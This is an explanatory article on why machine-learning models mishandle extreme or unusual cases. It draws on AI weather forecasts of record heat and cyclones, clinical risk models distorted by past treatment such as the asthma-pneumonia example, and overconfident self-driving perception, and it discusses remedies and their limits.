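The AI models were GraphCast from Google DeepMind, Pangu-Weather from Huawei Cloud and Fuxi from a team in Shanghai. They were compared with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Over the whole of 2020, all three AI models forecast wind more accurately than HRES at nearly every lead time, the time between a forecast and the weather it predicts. GraphCast and Fuxi also forecast temperature more accurately at most lead times. But HRES forecast record heat, cold and wind more accurately than all three at almost every lead time. Its advantage was greatest in short-range forecasts and shrank beyond five days.

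The AI forecasts were generally too cool for heat records and too warm for cold ones, and they included too few records. In two-day forecasts, their error grew almost linearly with the margin by which an event broke the record. The error in HRES forecasts of cold records was nearly constant regardless of the margin, and HRES tended to underestimate heat and wind only slightly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the AI models behave as if they had a *soft cap*, a limit near the most extreme value in their training data, which their forecasts seldom exceed by much. A physics-based model has no such cap because the same equations apply at 39°C and 41°C.

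A rigid cap and the pull toward the mean would both make the shortfall grow in a straight line, so the line alone does not show that there is a cap. A rigid cap would add a full degree of error for each extra degree of heat, whereas the pull toward the mean, which gives a shortfall of (1 − R²)(y − m), adds only 1 − R² of a degree.

The results at short lead times are harder to explain by the pull toward the mean. Weather is more predictable at short range, so R² should be closer to 1. If R² were 0.97, a forecast for a day 15° above the mean would fall short by less than half a degree. If the pull toward the mean were the only cause, HRES should have had little advantage at short range, but its advantage was greatest there.

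Zhang and colleagues also checked whether HRES had merely benefited from the forecaster's dilemma. They measured *precision*, the share of forecast records that happened, and *recall*, the share of actual records that the model forecast. Then they shifted all of a model's forecasts up or down by varying amounts, which trades misses against false alarms. If GraphCast's only problem were that its forecasts were too mild, a suitable upward shift should have let it match HRES. But HRES still had higher precision at the same recall. GraphCast was therefore worse at predicting which places and days would break records, even though its average error over the year was smaller. This is the study's best evidence that the AI models had a real weakness.

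Another check selected cases by forecast rather than by outcome, so it included false alarms. When HRES and a version of GraphCast adapted for daily operational use both forecast a record, HRES was again more accurate. That version of GraphCast was trained further on data from 2016 to 2021, which included the test year. This check is less decisive than the precision test because far fewer cases qualified and their selection depended partly on HRES's forecasts. A sound mean forecast should be right on average across all the days when GraphCast forecasts a record, but not necessarily across the subset of those days when HRES also forecasts one.

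The main result also held in 2018 and when the researchers kept only the largest record for each place and month. The set-up slightly favoured the AI models, whose starting data included observations from up to nine hours after the forecast began, compared with three hours for HRES. However, neighbouring cells count separately, so a single heatwave can produce many records, and the two years of weather contain far fewer independent events than records. The study also leaves out rainfall.

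In Tandon's *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (2026), Leonardo Olivetti, a weather researcher at Uppsala University who was not involved in the study, called the models an "older generation". Fischer told Tandon that the result was a "warning shot" against replacing physics-based models too quickly. *Physics-based Weather Models More Reliable Than AI for Extreme Events* (2026), a press release from Zhang's institute, KIT, recommends running both kinds of model in parallel.

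### Training without strong storms

Researchers can test extrapolation more directly by changing only a model's training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with FourCastNet, another AI weather model, in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A *gray swan* is an extreme event that is physically possible but absent from the available record.

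The lower the air pressure at the centre of a tropical cyclone, the stronger the storm. From training data for 1979 to 2015, the researchers removed every sample with a pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics. This took out a quarter of the data, including roughly all cyclones of Category 3 and above. As a control, they removed a random quarter but kept the strong cyclones. In two other versions, they removed strong cyclones only from the North Atlantic or only from the western Pacific. They trained FourCastNet five times on each of these four sets and five times on the complete data, which gave 25 models. They then tested the models on the 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5.

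Models trained on the complete data forecast these storms fairly well, although somewhat too weak. Removing a random quarter of the data made little difference. But when models were trained without the strong cyclones, their forecast storms almost stopped strengthening near the 988 hPa limit, and the pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. If a forecast began when the storm was already stronger than any in the training data, these models predicted that it would weaken.

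Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 85 mph in 24 hours in 2023. In almost all forecasts from models trained on data that included strong cyclones, Lee's pressure fell below 970 hPa. In every forecast from models trained without strong cyclones, it stayed above 980 hPa, and nothing in these forecasts indicated that they were unreliable.

All the models had the same design and the same loss, so the pull toward the mean can't easily explain such a difference. It could explain some of the smaller shortfall that remained when the data were complete. The models trained without strong cyclones forecast ordinary weather, weaker cyclones and storm paths about as well as the others, so those scores would not have revealed the problem. But the test was harsh, because the models had to extrapolate from Category 2 storms to Category 5, while many real records exceed the old one by only a little.

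The models trained without strong cyclones from just one ocean did much better. They forecast that storms there would strengthen, often to well below 970 hPa, and for 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms they did about as well as the models trained on complete data. They had apparently learned from strong cyclones elsewhere. The models trained without any strong tropical cyclones were not helped by the many equally low pressures in their data from storms outside the tropics. Those storms draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones draw theirs from condensing water vapour, so pressure and wind are related differently in the two. A model seems to need examples of the right kind of storm as well as of low pressure.

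### Dubai's rain

Learning from other regions probably also explains one of the best AI forecasts of a record event. In April 2024, a storm in Dubai caused widespread flooding and five reported deaths. In ERA5, the area around the city received 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, but the most in the training data for that area was 33 mm. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that GraphCast and ECMWF's AI model, AIFS, predicted peaks of more than 50 mm five days ahead. Fuxi got the timing and place right but predicted a peak of only about 25 mm.

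The forecasts far exceeded the local record, but they did not necessarily require extrapolation. Many storms of the same type had brought at least as much rain to other parts of the Northern Hemisphere. To test whether these storms mattered, the researchers trained GraphCast further on data in which they had capped the rainfall from similar storms outside the Dubai area at 30 mm in 12 hours. GraphCast's forecast for Dubai then dropped to just over 30 mm, although the model still predicted the large-scale winds and pressures correctly and its global accuracy hardly changed.

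This supports the idea that GraphCast had relied on storms elsewhere. But besides hiding heavy rain from the model, the experiment trained it to predict, wrongly, that storms of this type never bring more than 30 mm of rain. A cleaner test would train the model from scratch without the heavy storms, as the FourCastNet study did, but the researchers judged that too expensive.

Forecasts can be too weak even for storms well within the training range. The five heaviest similar rainstorms in the Northern Hemisphere between 2020 and 2023 each brought at least 90 mm in 12 hours. GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at 30 to 60 mm, though its training data included a storm with 126 mm. The researchers attribute much of this to smoothing. If a model forecasts a sharp peak of rain 50 km from where it falls, squared error penalizes the mistake twice, once for the rain that did not come and once for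 the rain that came elsewhere. Spreading moderate rain over both places gives a smaller loss, so training pulls forecasts toward the mean across the map. Neural networks also tend to learn broad patterns more readily than fine detail. Smoothing appears to have been Fuxi's main problem in Dubai, because its forecast one day ahead reached 44 mm.

The Dubai forecasts are somewhat at odds with the results on temperature records. Most of the heat records in Zhang and colleagues' test were also local, and higher temperatures had surely occurred elsewhere in the training data, yet the AI models still underestimated records across regions and seasons. Models evidently can't always apply what they learn from one region to another. They may do this less well for temperature, which depends heavily on local features such as altitude and soil moisture, but neither study tested that explanation.

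If the right examples don't exist, engineers may be able to create them. Physics-based models can simulate storms and heatwaves stronger than any on record, and Zhang and colleagues suggest adding these to the training data. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) look for small changes to a real storm's starting conditions that would have made it far worse. Their version of Hurricane Fiona (2022) follows a path like that of Hurricane Sandy, which struck the US East Coast in 2012, and its central pressure falls more than 20 hPa below Sandy's. Zhang and colleagues also recommend hybrid models, which either use learned components to replace only parts of a physics-based model or are penalised during training for forecasts that break physical laws. Such constraints may help, though the FourCastNet models trained on strong cyclones forecast them fairly well even while breaking a basic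 balance between wind and pressure near the storm's centre.

### Newer models and hurricanes

Many newer AI models are probabilistic. They produce an *ensemble*, a set of different forecasts of the same weather, and estimate an event's probability from the share of forecasts in which it happens. Their training scores the whole range of possible outcomes instead of just the mean, so it is less likely to teach them to smooth away sharp peaks. This addresses the pull toward the mean more directly than the problem of extrapolation. Zhang and colleagues expect probabilistic models to have similar trouble with records because they learn from the same historical data. Sebastian Engelke, a co-author, nevertheless told Tandon that such models are more likely to capture record events and that testing them is important.

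Hurricanes provide one such test, though mostly of strong storms rather than record ones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared three probabilistic AI models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 178 tropical cyclones, 53 of them from 2025. Google's FGN forecast a storm's location better than the ensemble did for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 with enough data to compare, and GenCast, an earlier Google model, did so for 78%. Both were also better at placing the strongest winds and lowest pressures within a storm.

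The peak winds were still too weak, while those in the physics-based ensemble were within 10% of the reference on average. The bias comes partly from the training data, because ERA5 itself underestimates the strongest winds in cyclones. FGN and GenCast were later trained further on ECMWF's operational data, which have stronger winds, but this did not remove the bias. The forecaster's dilemma may also explain part of the shortfall. The test included only storms that eventually reached hurricane strength, and even a perfect ensemble would, on average, forecast lower winds for such storms than actually occurred. Because of this selection, the test also could not count false alarms, in which a model forecasts a hurricane that never forms.

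The success with location makes sense because large-scale winds steer cyclones, and these winds are usually ordinary even when the storm is extreme. Rare paths can still be hard to predict. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted the paths of cyclones from 2020 to 2024 better than physics-based models overall, but did worse on sudden turns such as that of Typhoon Khanun in 2023. AI ensembles are not always better on ordinary paths either. Chalumeau and colleagues cite another benchmark, TCBench, in which a US physics-based ensemble outperformed the AI ensembles it was compared with.

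Google DeepMind's WeatherNext Cyclones addresses the problem of forecasting cyclone winds that are too weak by learning from better wind measurements. In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) trained the model on global weather data and a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. The database takes up about 10 megabytes, compared with about 20 terabytes for the weather data, but it contains each storm's measured strength, which the coarse weather grid blurs. The model had to predict that strength as a separate output. This partly resembles giving rare examples more weight, but it also adds information the weather data lacked.

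In 2023 and 2024, the model's five-day forecasts of a storm's position were off by 230 km on average, compared with 370 km for ECMWF's ensemble. Its three-day wind speed forecasts were 3.75 knots more accurate than those of HAFS, a specialised US hurricane model. The 2025 results, which cover the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific, also showed smaller position errors.

*Rapid intensification*, when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots in 24 hours, is among the hardest events to predict. Alet and colleagues measured success as correct alarms divided by the total of correct alarms, false alarms and misses. False alarms lower the score, so a model that always predicted rapid intensification would not score well. The best existing models scored just under 0.3, and WeatherNext Cyclones scored 0.5.

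Google reported these results itself, with co-authors from the US National Hurricane Center. The centre's forecasters received the model's experimental forecasts during the 2025 Atlantic season and began using them to prepare official forecasts. When Alet and colleagues added the model to the average of other models that the centre uses as guidance, errors in storm position fell by 28% on average and errors in wind speed by 6%. At longer lead times, the existing average predicted wind speed better than WeatherNext Cyclones alone, so the physics-based models in it still provided information that the AI model lacked.

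WeatherNext Cyclones provides strong evidence that an AI model can forecast dangerous storms well when it has suitable examples of them. It provides much less evidence about storms beyond the range of the model's training data, because the main results combine storms of many strengths. The model is fast enough to produce 1,000 forecasts of the same storm instead of the usual 50, which helps it forecast unlikely outcomes. Each of 50 forecasts represents 2% of the total, so a set of 50 cannot distinguish a 0.1% chance of destructive wind from a 1% chance. That difference matters to someone whose precautions cost a thousandth of the loss they would prevent, and who should therefore act at a 0.1% chance. For such a person, 1,000 forecasts made seven days ahead were more valuable than 50 made five days ahead.

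## How good care makes dangerous cases look safe

When hospital staff recognise a dangerous condition and treat it well, most of the patients survive, so the records show the condition followed by a good outcome. A system trained on those records can learn that the condition is fairly safe. This can happen with common conditions as well as rare ones, and more records of the same kind do not correct it. Weather records do not have this problem, because forecasters cannot weaken a storm and the records show how strong it was.

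### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known example comes from a US project of the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which costs less and is safer for people who don't need a hospital. As Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, recount, neural networks made the most accurate predictions. On one set of records they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weighted score for each fact about the patient. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen one who survived. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.)

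The project also tried a program that produced readable rules. One was that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but the pattern in the data was real. Patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment brought their death rate below that of other patients.

The team knew several ways to stop a neural network from learning that asthma lowers risk, such as retraining it without the asthma patients. They were more worried about similar patterns that nobody had spotted. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy was protective. The team therefore chose logistic regression, which had made the same mistake about asthma, but in a single number that anyone could find and change. Nobody used the neural networks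 on patients.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of readable model to one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom had died. The model contained the asthma pattern and two others that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death, and the researchers suspect that the reason in both cases was early and aggressive care.

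There is less evidence for this explanation than the story's fame suggests. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) recalls that when the team asked its doctors about the rule, they thought asthma patients had "probably" gone quickly into hospital or intensive care. The doctors added that people with asthma probably watch their breathing and seek help sooner. Neither explanation rests on a comparison between asthma patients who received intensive care and similar ones who didn't. The data also covered only people in hospital. If doctors admitted asthma patients with milder pneumonia than other patients, the asthma patients in the records would have been less ill to begin with, at least in ways the recorded measurements didn't capture.

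Sending asthma patients home would have removed only some of this special care. They would have lost the intensive treatment but kept the habit of seeking help early, so nobody knows how far their death rate would have risen.

### Risk with and without the care

Suppose that, without intensive care, pneumonia would kill 20% of patients with asthma and 10% of other patients. Doctors know that asthma raises the risk, so they send every asthma patient to intensive care, which cuts their death rate to 5%. The other patients get ordinary care, and their death rate stays at 10%.

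| Patients | Deaths without intensive care | Deaths in the records |
|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 20% | 5% |
| Without asthma | 10% | 10% |

A system that learns from these records estimates a 5% risk of death for asthma patients. If the hospital sends home everyone with an estimated risk below 8%, the asthma patients lose the intensive care and their risk returns to 20%, so 200 of every 1,000 die instead of 50.

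The system estimated P(Y = 1 | asthma), where Y is 1 if the patient dies. This is the risk under the care that such patients received in the past. The hospital needed P(Y⁰ = 1 | asthma), where Y⁰ is the outcome the patient would have without intensive care. Here the first is 5% and the second is 20%, although the two often look interchangeable in ordinary prediction. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) calls the first the risk "under current care" and the second a potential risk.

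A risk estimate should exclude the effect of only the treatment being considered. *Treatment use in prognostic model research* gives the example of choosing patients with kidney failure for a transplant. All of them receive dialysis, so the useful figure is their risk with dialysis but without a transplant.

Past care doesn't have to reverse a pattern to distort it. If doctors send only a share q of the asthma patients to intensive care, and choose them at random, the records show a risk of

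q × 5% + (1 − q) × 20%

The recorded risk falls below 10% only when q is more than two-thirds. When q is a half, it is 12.5%. Asthma still looks more dangerous than no asthma, as a doctor would expect, but the gap has shrunk from 10 percentage points to 2.5. An error like this is harder to notice than a rule that contradicts medical knowledge.

The remedies for rare cases do not help here. Training on a million asthma patients instead of a hundred makes the system estimate the 5% more precisely. Giving those patients extra weight in the loss also pushes the estimate towards 5%. Lowering the threshold to 4% would keep asthma patients in hospital, but it would also admit everyone else.

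Removing asthma from the inputs does not fix the problem either. If one patient in ten has asthma, a system with no information about it will estimate a risk of 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 10%, or 9.5%, for everybody. That is less than half the true risk for an asthma patient who goes home. The system may also detect asthma indirectly from other inputs, such as wheezing.

Retraining the system on what happened after it went into use would raise the estimate to 20%, but only because more patients had died. Asthma patients would then go back to intensive care, and the next set of records would show 5% again.

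### When an accurate forecast does harm

Asthma patients did die less often, so the system's prediction was right for some purposes. Caruana gives the example of an insurance company deciding how much money to set aside. The company needs to know how many patients will die given the treatment they will actually receive, and a model that includes the asthma pattern will predict this better than one that doesn't. A hospital could use the same forecast to plan its beds. But the forecast fails if the hospital uses it to decide who gets the treatment, because its accuracy depends on asthma patients continuing to get that treatment.

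The same problem affects a model in use today. Family doctors in the UK use QRISK3, which estimates a person's risk of heart disease and stroke over ten years, to help decide who should take statins. Van Geloven and colleagues point out that its developers didn't account for people in the data who began taking statins during those years. Someone may therefore get a low estimate partly because similar people received the drug. Statins cut risk by much less than three-quarters, so the distortion is probably much smaller than in the asthma example.

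*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that hospitals can miss such harm even if they check whether a model stays accurate after they start using it. In the paper's main example, a hospital wants to give fewer dying cancer patients radiotherapy because of its side effects, so it keeps the treatment for those whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours lose the treatment because they have the worse outlook, even though their tumours respond better to it.

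To add invented figures to their example, suppose that half the patients have slow-growing tumours and that 60% of these survive for six months, with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive that long with radiotherapy and 20% without.

| Policy | Survival, slow-growing | Survival, fast-growing | AUC of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 60% | 40% | 0.60 |
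| Treat only those the model expects to live longest | 60% | 20% | 0.71 |

The model's AUC goes up because it has harmed the patients for whom it predicted an early death. Anyone monitoring only the AUC would count the increase as a success.

A falling AUC is just as ambiguous. In the asthma example it would fall because the patients the system rated safest would now die most often. But it can also fall when a model works well. If doctors give a new treatment to the patients with the highest predicted risk and save many of them, the predictions will look less accurate, and the hospital might withdraw a model that was helping doctors save lives.

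Calibration has a similar problem. Suppose a model gives one group of patients a 10% risk of death, and 10% of them die both before and after doctors begin to use it. Then the model has not changed that group's death rate. Under their assumptions, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that is well calibrated at both times is useless for choosing treatment, because either the model changed nobody's treatment or the change had no effect.

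Those assumptions are narrow. The proofs cover one yes-or-no fact about the patient, one treatment, and a past in which doctors treated either everyone or no one, so they do not cover the asthma case. They show that a harmful model can look good, but not how many real models are harmful and look good. To test a model, the researchers prefer a trial that gives it to only some doctors, chosen at random, and then compares the two groups' patient outcomes.

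### Traces of treatment in the records

Doctors often start a treatment when a measurement passes a round number. The underlying danger probably changes smoothly with the measurement, so a sudden change in the death rate at that number suggests that treatment is having an effect. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, searched for such changes in the old pneumonia records and in three sets of intensive-care records from one Boston hospital, which together span about three decades. Their model fits a separate curve for each measurement, showing how the risk of death varies with it after allowing for the others.

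They found jumps in risk, such as a sharp rise among pneumonia patients when systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two usual figures) fell below 80. They also found what they call *paradoxical risk*, where sicker patients die less often than healthier ones because they get more effective treatment. In the pneumonia records, the odds of death were more than 30% lower with a history of chest pain, 20% lower with asthma and 18% lower with chronic lung disease. Caruana and colleagues had used the same records, so the result confirms that the pattern doesn't depend on one method, but it isn't independent evidence of the cause.

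The newest Boston records are more informative because they include treatments. High blood sodium is dangerous, and the risk of death rose once sodium exceeded 145 units, as expected. But the risk began to fall at about 150, and patients above 155 were less likely to die than patients at 145. Use of water and electrolyte treatments increased over the same range. For creatinine, which builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, the risk was highest at moderately raised levels of 3 to 5 mg/dL and dropped sharply at severe levels. Use of continuous dialysis rose steeply at 3 mg/dL and again at 6.

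Lengerich and colleagues take this as a hint that earlier treatment could save patients with moderately high levels. They may be right, but the creatinine curve could also reflect people on long-term dialysis, who normally have very high creatinine and may reach intensive care for less deadly reasons than people whose kidneys have suddenly failed. The researchers say that proving a causal link would require studies that follow new patients, and that some of the jumps may come from having few patients in part of the range.

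Comparing the three sets of records also shows that a model's errors depend on when its data were collected. Over time, the sudden rises in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 became smoother, and high blood urea, another kidney measurement, was associated with less danger. The creatinine paradox grew stronger between the second set and the third. If better treatment caused that change, it also led any model trained on the newer data to rate severe kidney trouble as safer.

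### Constructed patients in intensive care

Another way to examine these models is to give them patients whose danger ought to be obvious. In *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025) tested models that use 48 hours of intensive-care readings to predict whether a patient will die in hospital. The main models had learned from a dataset of about 21,000 real stays, 13% of which ended in death. The researchers took records of survivors with healthy readings and changed the readings to construct 177,507 cases, nearly all of them from five real patients.

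A model counted as recognising a case if it estimated a risk of death above its alarm threshold, which was about 22% in the main tests. In the headline result, the models failed to recognise 66% of "injuries", which probably means cases with low scores on the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness based on eye, speech and movement responses. The results for vital signs, such as temperature, breathing rate and blood pressure, were as follows.

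| Model | Recognised, one critical sign | Recognised, several critical signs |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 37.7% | 6.2% |
| LSTM | 37.8% | 45.7% |
| Channel-wise LSTM | 22.4% | 69.3% |

An LSTM is a neural network that processes readings in time order, and the channel-wise version handles each vital sign separately before combining them. None of the three models responded to abnormally slow breathing. The channel-wise LSTM estimated an average risk of only 5% for abnormally fast breathing, and its estimate hardly changed when blood sugar became dangerously high or low.

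These percentages probably exaggerate the danger to real patients. The single-sign cases combine one critical reading, sustained for two days, with healthy values for everything else, which is rare in real illness. Someone who has been breathing far too fast for 48 hours will usually have an abnormal heart rate or oxygen level as well. The channel-wise LSTM did three times as well when several signs were critical together, which suggests that it had learned to associate danger with combinations of critical signs.

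The labels are a bigger problem. Two doctors reviewed only 18 of the cases. The researchers inferred the other 177,489 labels from published ranges for healthy people, and counted any patient whose reading stayed in the critical range as a death. But a reading can be dangerous without giving an intensive-care patient a 22% chance of dying.

In the same paper's breast cancer tests, the researchers changed the recorded grade of patients' tumours, where grade 4 is the most aggressive, and expected the model to predict death within five years for grades 2 to 4. When they assigned grade 4 to patients who had in fact survived, the model raised an alarm for only 6.7% of them. But of the 3,002 real patients with grade 4 tumours in the data, 2,362 (79%) survived for five years. The model raised an alarm only when the estimated chance of survival fell below 71%, so on the grade alone it was right not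 to raise one.

Even the 12 intensive-care cases of gradual decline that doctors did review are hard to interpret. The three models recognised 44% of them on average. To create the cases, the researchers repeatedly changed a healthy record in whatever direction most increased the LSTM's error, which moved the record towards the boundary between the LSTM's two answers. The LSTM's average estimates for these cases were 22% or 23%, at the threshold, so whether a case counted as recognised depended on a tiny difference.

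These objections don't account for all of the failures. When all six vital signs were critically high, logistic regression always estimated a lower risk than it did for the healthy record from which the case came. The channel-wise LSTM gave one patient with impaired consciousness a 1% risk of death. When the researchers improved only the movement score, from 1 to 3, its estimate rose to 58%. No choice of label would justify that increase, although the case with the 1% estimate was strange because the patient opens his eyes and talks normally but makes no movement at all.

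### Past care, rarity or the wrong kind of model?

Pias and colleagues mostly blame the data. Few patients had readings in the critical ranges, and the average readings of patients who died were similar to those of survivors. By one measure of distance between datasets, the cases with several critical signs were 33.4 from the training data, compared with 12.4 for the ordinary test set.

Pias and colleagues also tried rebalancing with oversampling and class weights, but neither helped much. One oversampling method made the LSTM respond better to high blood pressure but worse to other signs. Class weights helped slightly with low blood pressure in models trained on a second collection of records, but harmed the original models. They conclude that there are too many possible dangerous cases for rebalancing to cover.

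Rarity could still be the cause. The methods balanced deaths against survivals but did not balance critical readings against normal ones, and oversampling created artificial patients from the patients in the data who had died. If few of those patients had extremely slow breathing, few of the artificial ones would have it. Adding many more real patients with extreme readings might have helped.

Past care could contribute in two ways. First, staff treat dangerously low blood sugar within minutes, so good care should have made two days at a critical level rare in the records as well as survivable. Second, treatment produces some of the readings. A sedated patient on a ventilator scores low on the coma scale without having a brain injury, and the machine largely sets the breathing rate. But Pias and colleagues did not compare treated with untreated patients, so this is a plausible guess. Rarity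 explains the channel-wise LSTM's flat response to blood sugar at least as well, since past care would have had to cancel the danger almost exactly to produce it.

The design of logistic regression explains much of this failure. The model can only raise or lower its risk estimate steadily as an input increases, but very low and very high temperatures are both dangerous. Here it had learned that higher temperatures meant lower risk, so it could not identify a fever as dangerous.

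The neural networks were also tiny by current standards. The LSTM had 7,569 adjustable numbers, the channel-wise version had 153,025, and a *transformer*, the type of network behind most chatbots, had about 294,000. The transformer responded better than the LSTM to several signs but still missed slow breathing and high temperatures. A random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees, responded well to most vital signs. It was also trained only on patient data, which counts against the paper's broad conclusion that such models are "grossly insufficient".

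### Correcting the model

If doctors can read a model, they can correct it. The one that Caruana and colleagues fitted to the pneumonia records has the form

log odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

where β₀ is a constant, each fⱼ is a curve for one fact about the patient, such as age, and each fⱼₖ covers a pair of facts. A doctor can look at every curve. The one for asthma is a simple choice between two values, and the doctor can delete it or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. This did not require a sacrifice in accuracy. The model's AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest.

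But the corrected value cannot be worked out from the records. In the invented example, deleting the asthma curve would leave asthma patients with an estimate of about 10%, half their real risk at home. Someone has to supply the rest of the correction from medical knowledge. Doctors also have to notice that a curve is wrong. This is easier in the pneumonia model, which has 56 terms, than in a second model the same researchers built to predict which patients would return to hospital, which has more than 4,000.

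A more ambitious remedy is to directly estimate the risk a patient would face without treatment. Adding treatment as another input and switching it off isn't enough. Van Geloven and colleagues tried this with PREDICT, a model of heart disease and stroke built from the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes blood-pressure medication, it estimated a five-year risk of 15%. When they changed the entry to "no medication", the estimate fell to 11%, even though the drug does not cause heart disease. People who take it tend to have had high blood pressure for longer, and the model has no information about that, so here past care makes patients appear to be at higher risk instead of lower.

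The choice of outcome can have a similar effect. *The Disconnect Between Development and Intended Use of Clinical Prediction Models* explains that a Covid-19 model predicting "death or intensive care" will assign high risk to the kinds of patient doctors already chose for intensive care, whether or not those patients were about to die.

Causal methods try to compare similar cases. Suppose there are 1,000 pneumonia patients with asthma, half of them breathing well and half badly. Without intensive care, 10% of those breathing well and 30% of those breathing badly would die, or 20% overall. Doctors send half of those breathing well and 90% of those breathing badly to intensive care. That leaves 250 patients breathing well, of whom 25 die, and 50 breathing badly, of whom 15 die. The death rate among these remaining patients is 40 out of 300, or 13%. This is lower than the 20% risk without intensive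 care because doctors had already picked out most of the sickest.

To correct this, a statistician can count each untreated patient twice if they were breathing well, because half of those patients went untreated, and ten times if they were breathing badly, because only a tenth of those did. This gives 25 × 2 + 15 × 10 = 200 deaths among 1,000 patients, the correct 20%. *Using marginal structural models to adjust for treatment drop‐in* applies this kind of method to drugs such as statins, which patients may start at any time during a study.

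The method works only if some patients of every kind went untreated. If doctors had sent everyone who was breathing badly to intensive care, there would be no untreated patients like them to count ten times. The method also needs a record of everything that influenced both the doctors' choice and the patient's chances. If doctors acted on how frightened or exhausted a patient looked, and nobody wrote that down, the answer will be wrong. A randomised trial would avoid both problems, but hospitals can't ethically withhold intensive care from people who seem to need it.

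A correct risk estimate may look wrong when checked against patients who received treatment. Suppose a model correctly estimates that asthma patients would have a 20% risk of dying without intensive care, and a hospital compares this with its own records, in which 5% died after receiving that care. *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model* shows why the model would wrongly appear to overestimate the risk. An engineer who adjusted the model to match the records would reintroduce the original error.

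Hospitals can also restrict a model, for example with a rule that it never recommends sending home a pneumonia patient who has asthma. Engineers can prevent the predicted risk from falling as creatinine rises, though the prediction may then stay flat where the untreated danger is still increasing. Pias and colleagues suggest applying medical rules before the model, so that patients who are obviously in danger never depend on its estimate. They admit that writing such rules for readings that change over time would take a lot of work, and that software for flagging unfamiliar patients might flag too many. They also propose using language models as a filter, because these probably contain basic medical knowledge, but they did not test one.

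Rules and limits depend on somebody already knowing about the danger. The pneumonia team learned about the problem with asthma because a readable program happened to produce a rule that looked absurd. The program produced no such rule about chest pain, and about twenty years passed before anyone noticed that chest pain showed the same pattern.

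## Self-driving cars and the recognition of exceptions

A driverless car often has only a few seconds to recognise an unusual situation and then needs a safe response, whereas a hospital that distrusts its model can ask a doctor. Investigators have reconstructed several failures of self-driving cars in detail, in one case to a tenth of a second. Their reports are good evidence on whether a system detected that a case was special and, if it did, whether it still applied the wrong rule.

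### When to act alone

*Selective prediction* means letting a system act alone only when its confidence is above some threshold. Let c be the software's estimated chance that its answer is right, E the harm of a wrong answer, and R the cost of stopping or asking a person. If the person always gets it right, acting alone is the cheaper choice when (1 − c) × E is less than R, or

c > 1 − R/E

If a mistake is 1,000 times as bad as a request for help, the car should act alone only when its confidence is above 99.9%.

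Requesting help when confidence is low works best in scenes that are familiar but unclear, such as a traffic light in strong glare. In an invented example, a car encounters 10,000 scenes and would get 50 wrong, 40 because of glare or darkness and 10 because the scene is unlike anything in its training data. It requests help with the 200 scenes where its confidence is lowest. These include 38 of the 40 errors from glare or darkness but only 2 of the 10 from novel scenes. The error rate in the scenes it handles alone drops from 0.5% to 0.1%, which looks excellent, but 8 of the 10 remaining errors are in novel scenes.

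Confidence can be high in a novel scene because of the way software usually calculates it. Imagine a program that tells cyclists from pedestrians by speed alone. It has learned from pedestrians moving at 1 or 2 metres per second and cyclists at 4 to 7, and it uses the formula

chance of cyclist = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = 2 × (speed − 3)

The program gives a 50% chance that something moving at 3 metres per second is a cyclist, and a 98% chance at 5. For a motorcycle moving at 15 metres per second, it gives a chance of only about 4 in 100 billion that it is anything other than a cyclist. The formula allows only two answers, whose probabilities must add up to 100%. It calculates them from how far a case lies from the dividing line between the two, regardless of whether the training data had any examples nearby. Neural networks use far more complicated formulas, but they can fail in the same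 way. Good calibration on past data doesn't rule this out, because that data contained few or no such cases.

For this reason, Koopman calls knowing when to ask for help "a huge technical challenge." More training does not always solve the problem. Jutta Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre at OCAD University in Toronto, has described testing several early driving systems on a friend who moves her wheelchair backwards by pushing with her feet. All of them would have run her over. The developers attributed this to the systems' immaturity and trained them on more examples of people in wheelchairs. When Treviranus retested them, they made the same mistake with more confidence.

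A plausible reason is that nearly all the new examples showed wheelchairs moving forwards, which would have strengthened the system's prediction that people in wheelchairs will move in the direction they are facing. This demonstration shows that extra training can make a system more confident in an error, but not how often that happens or whether current systems would do the same.

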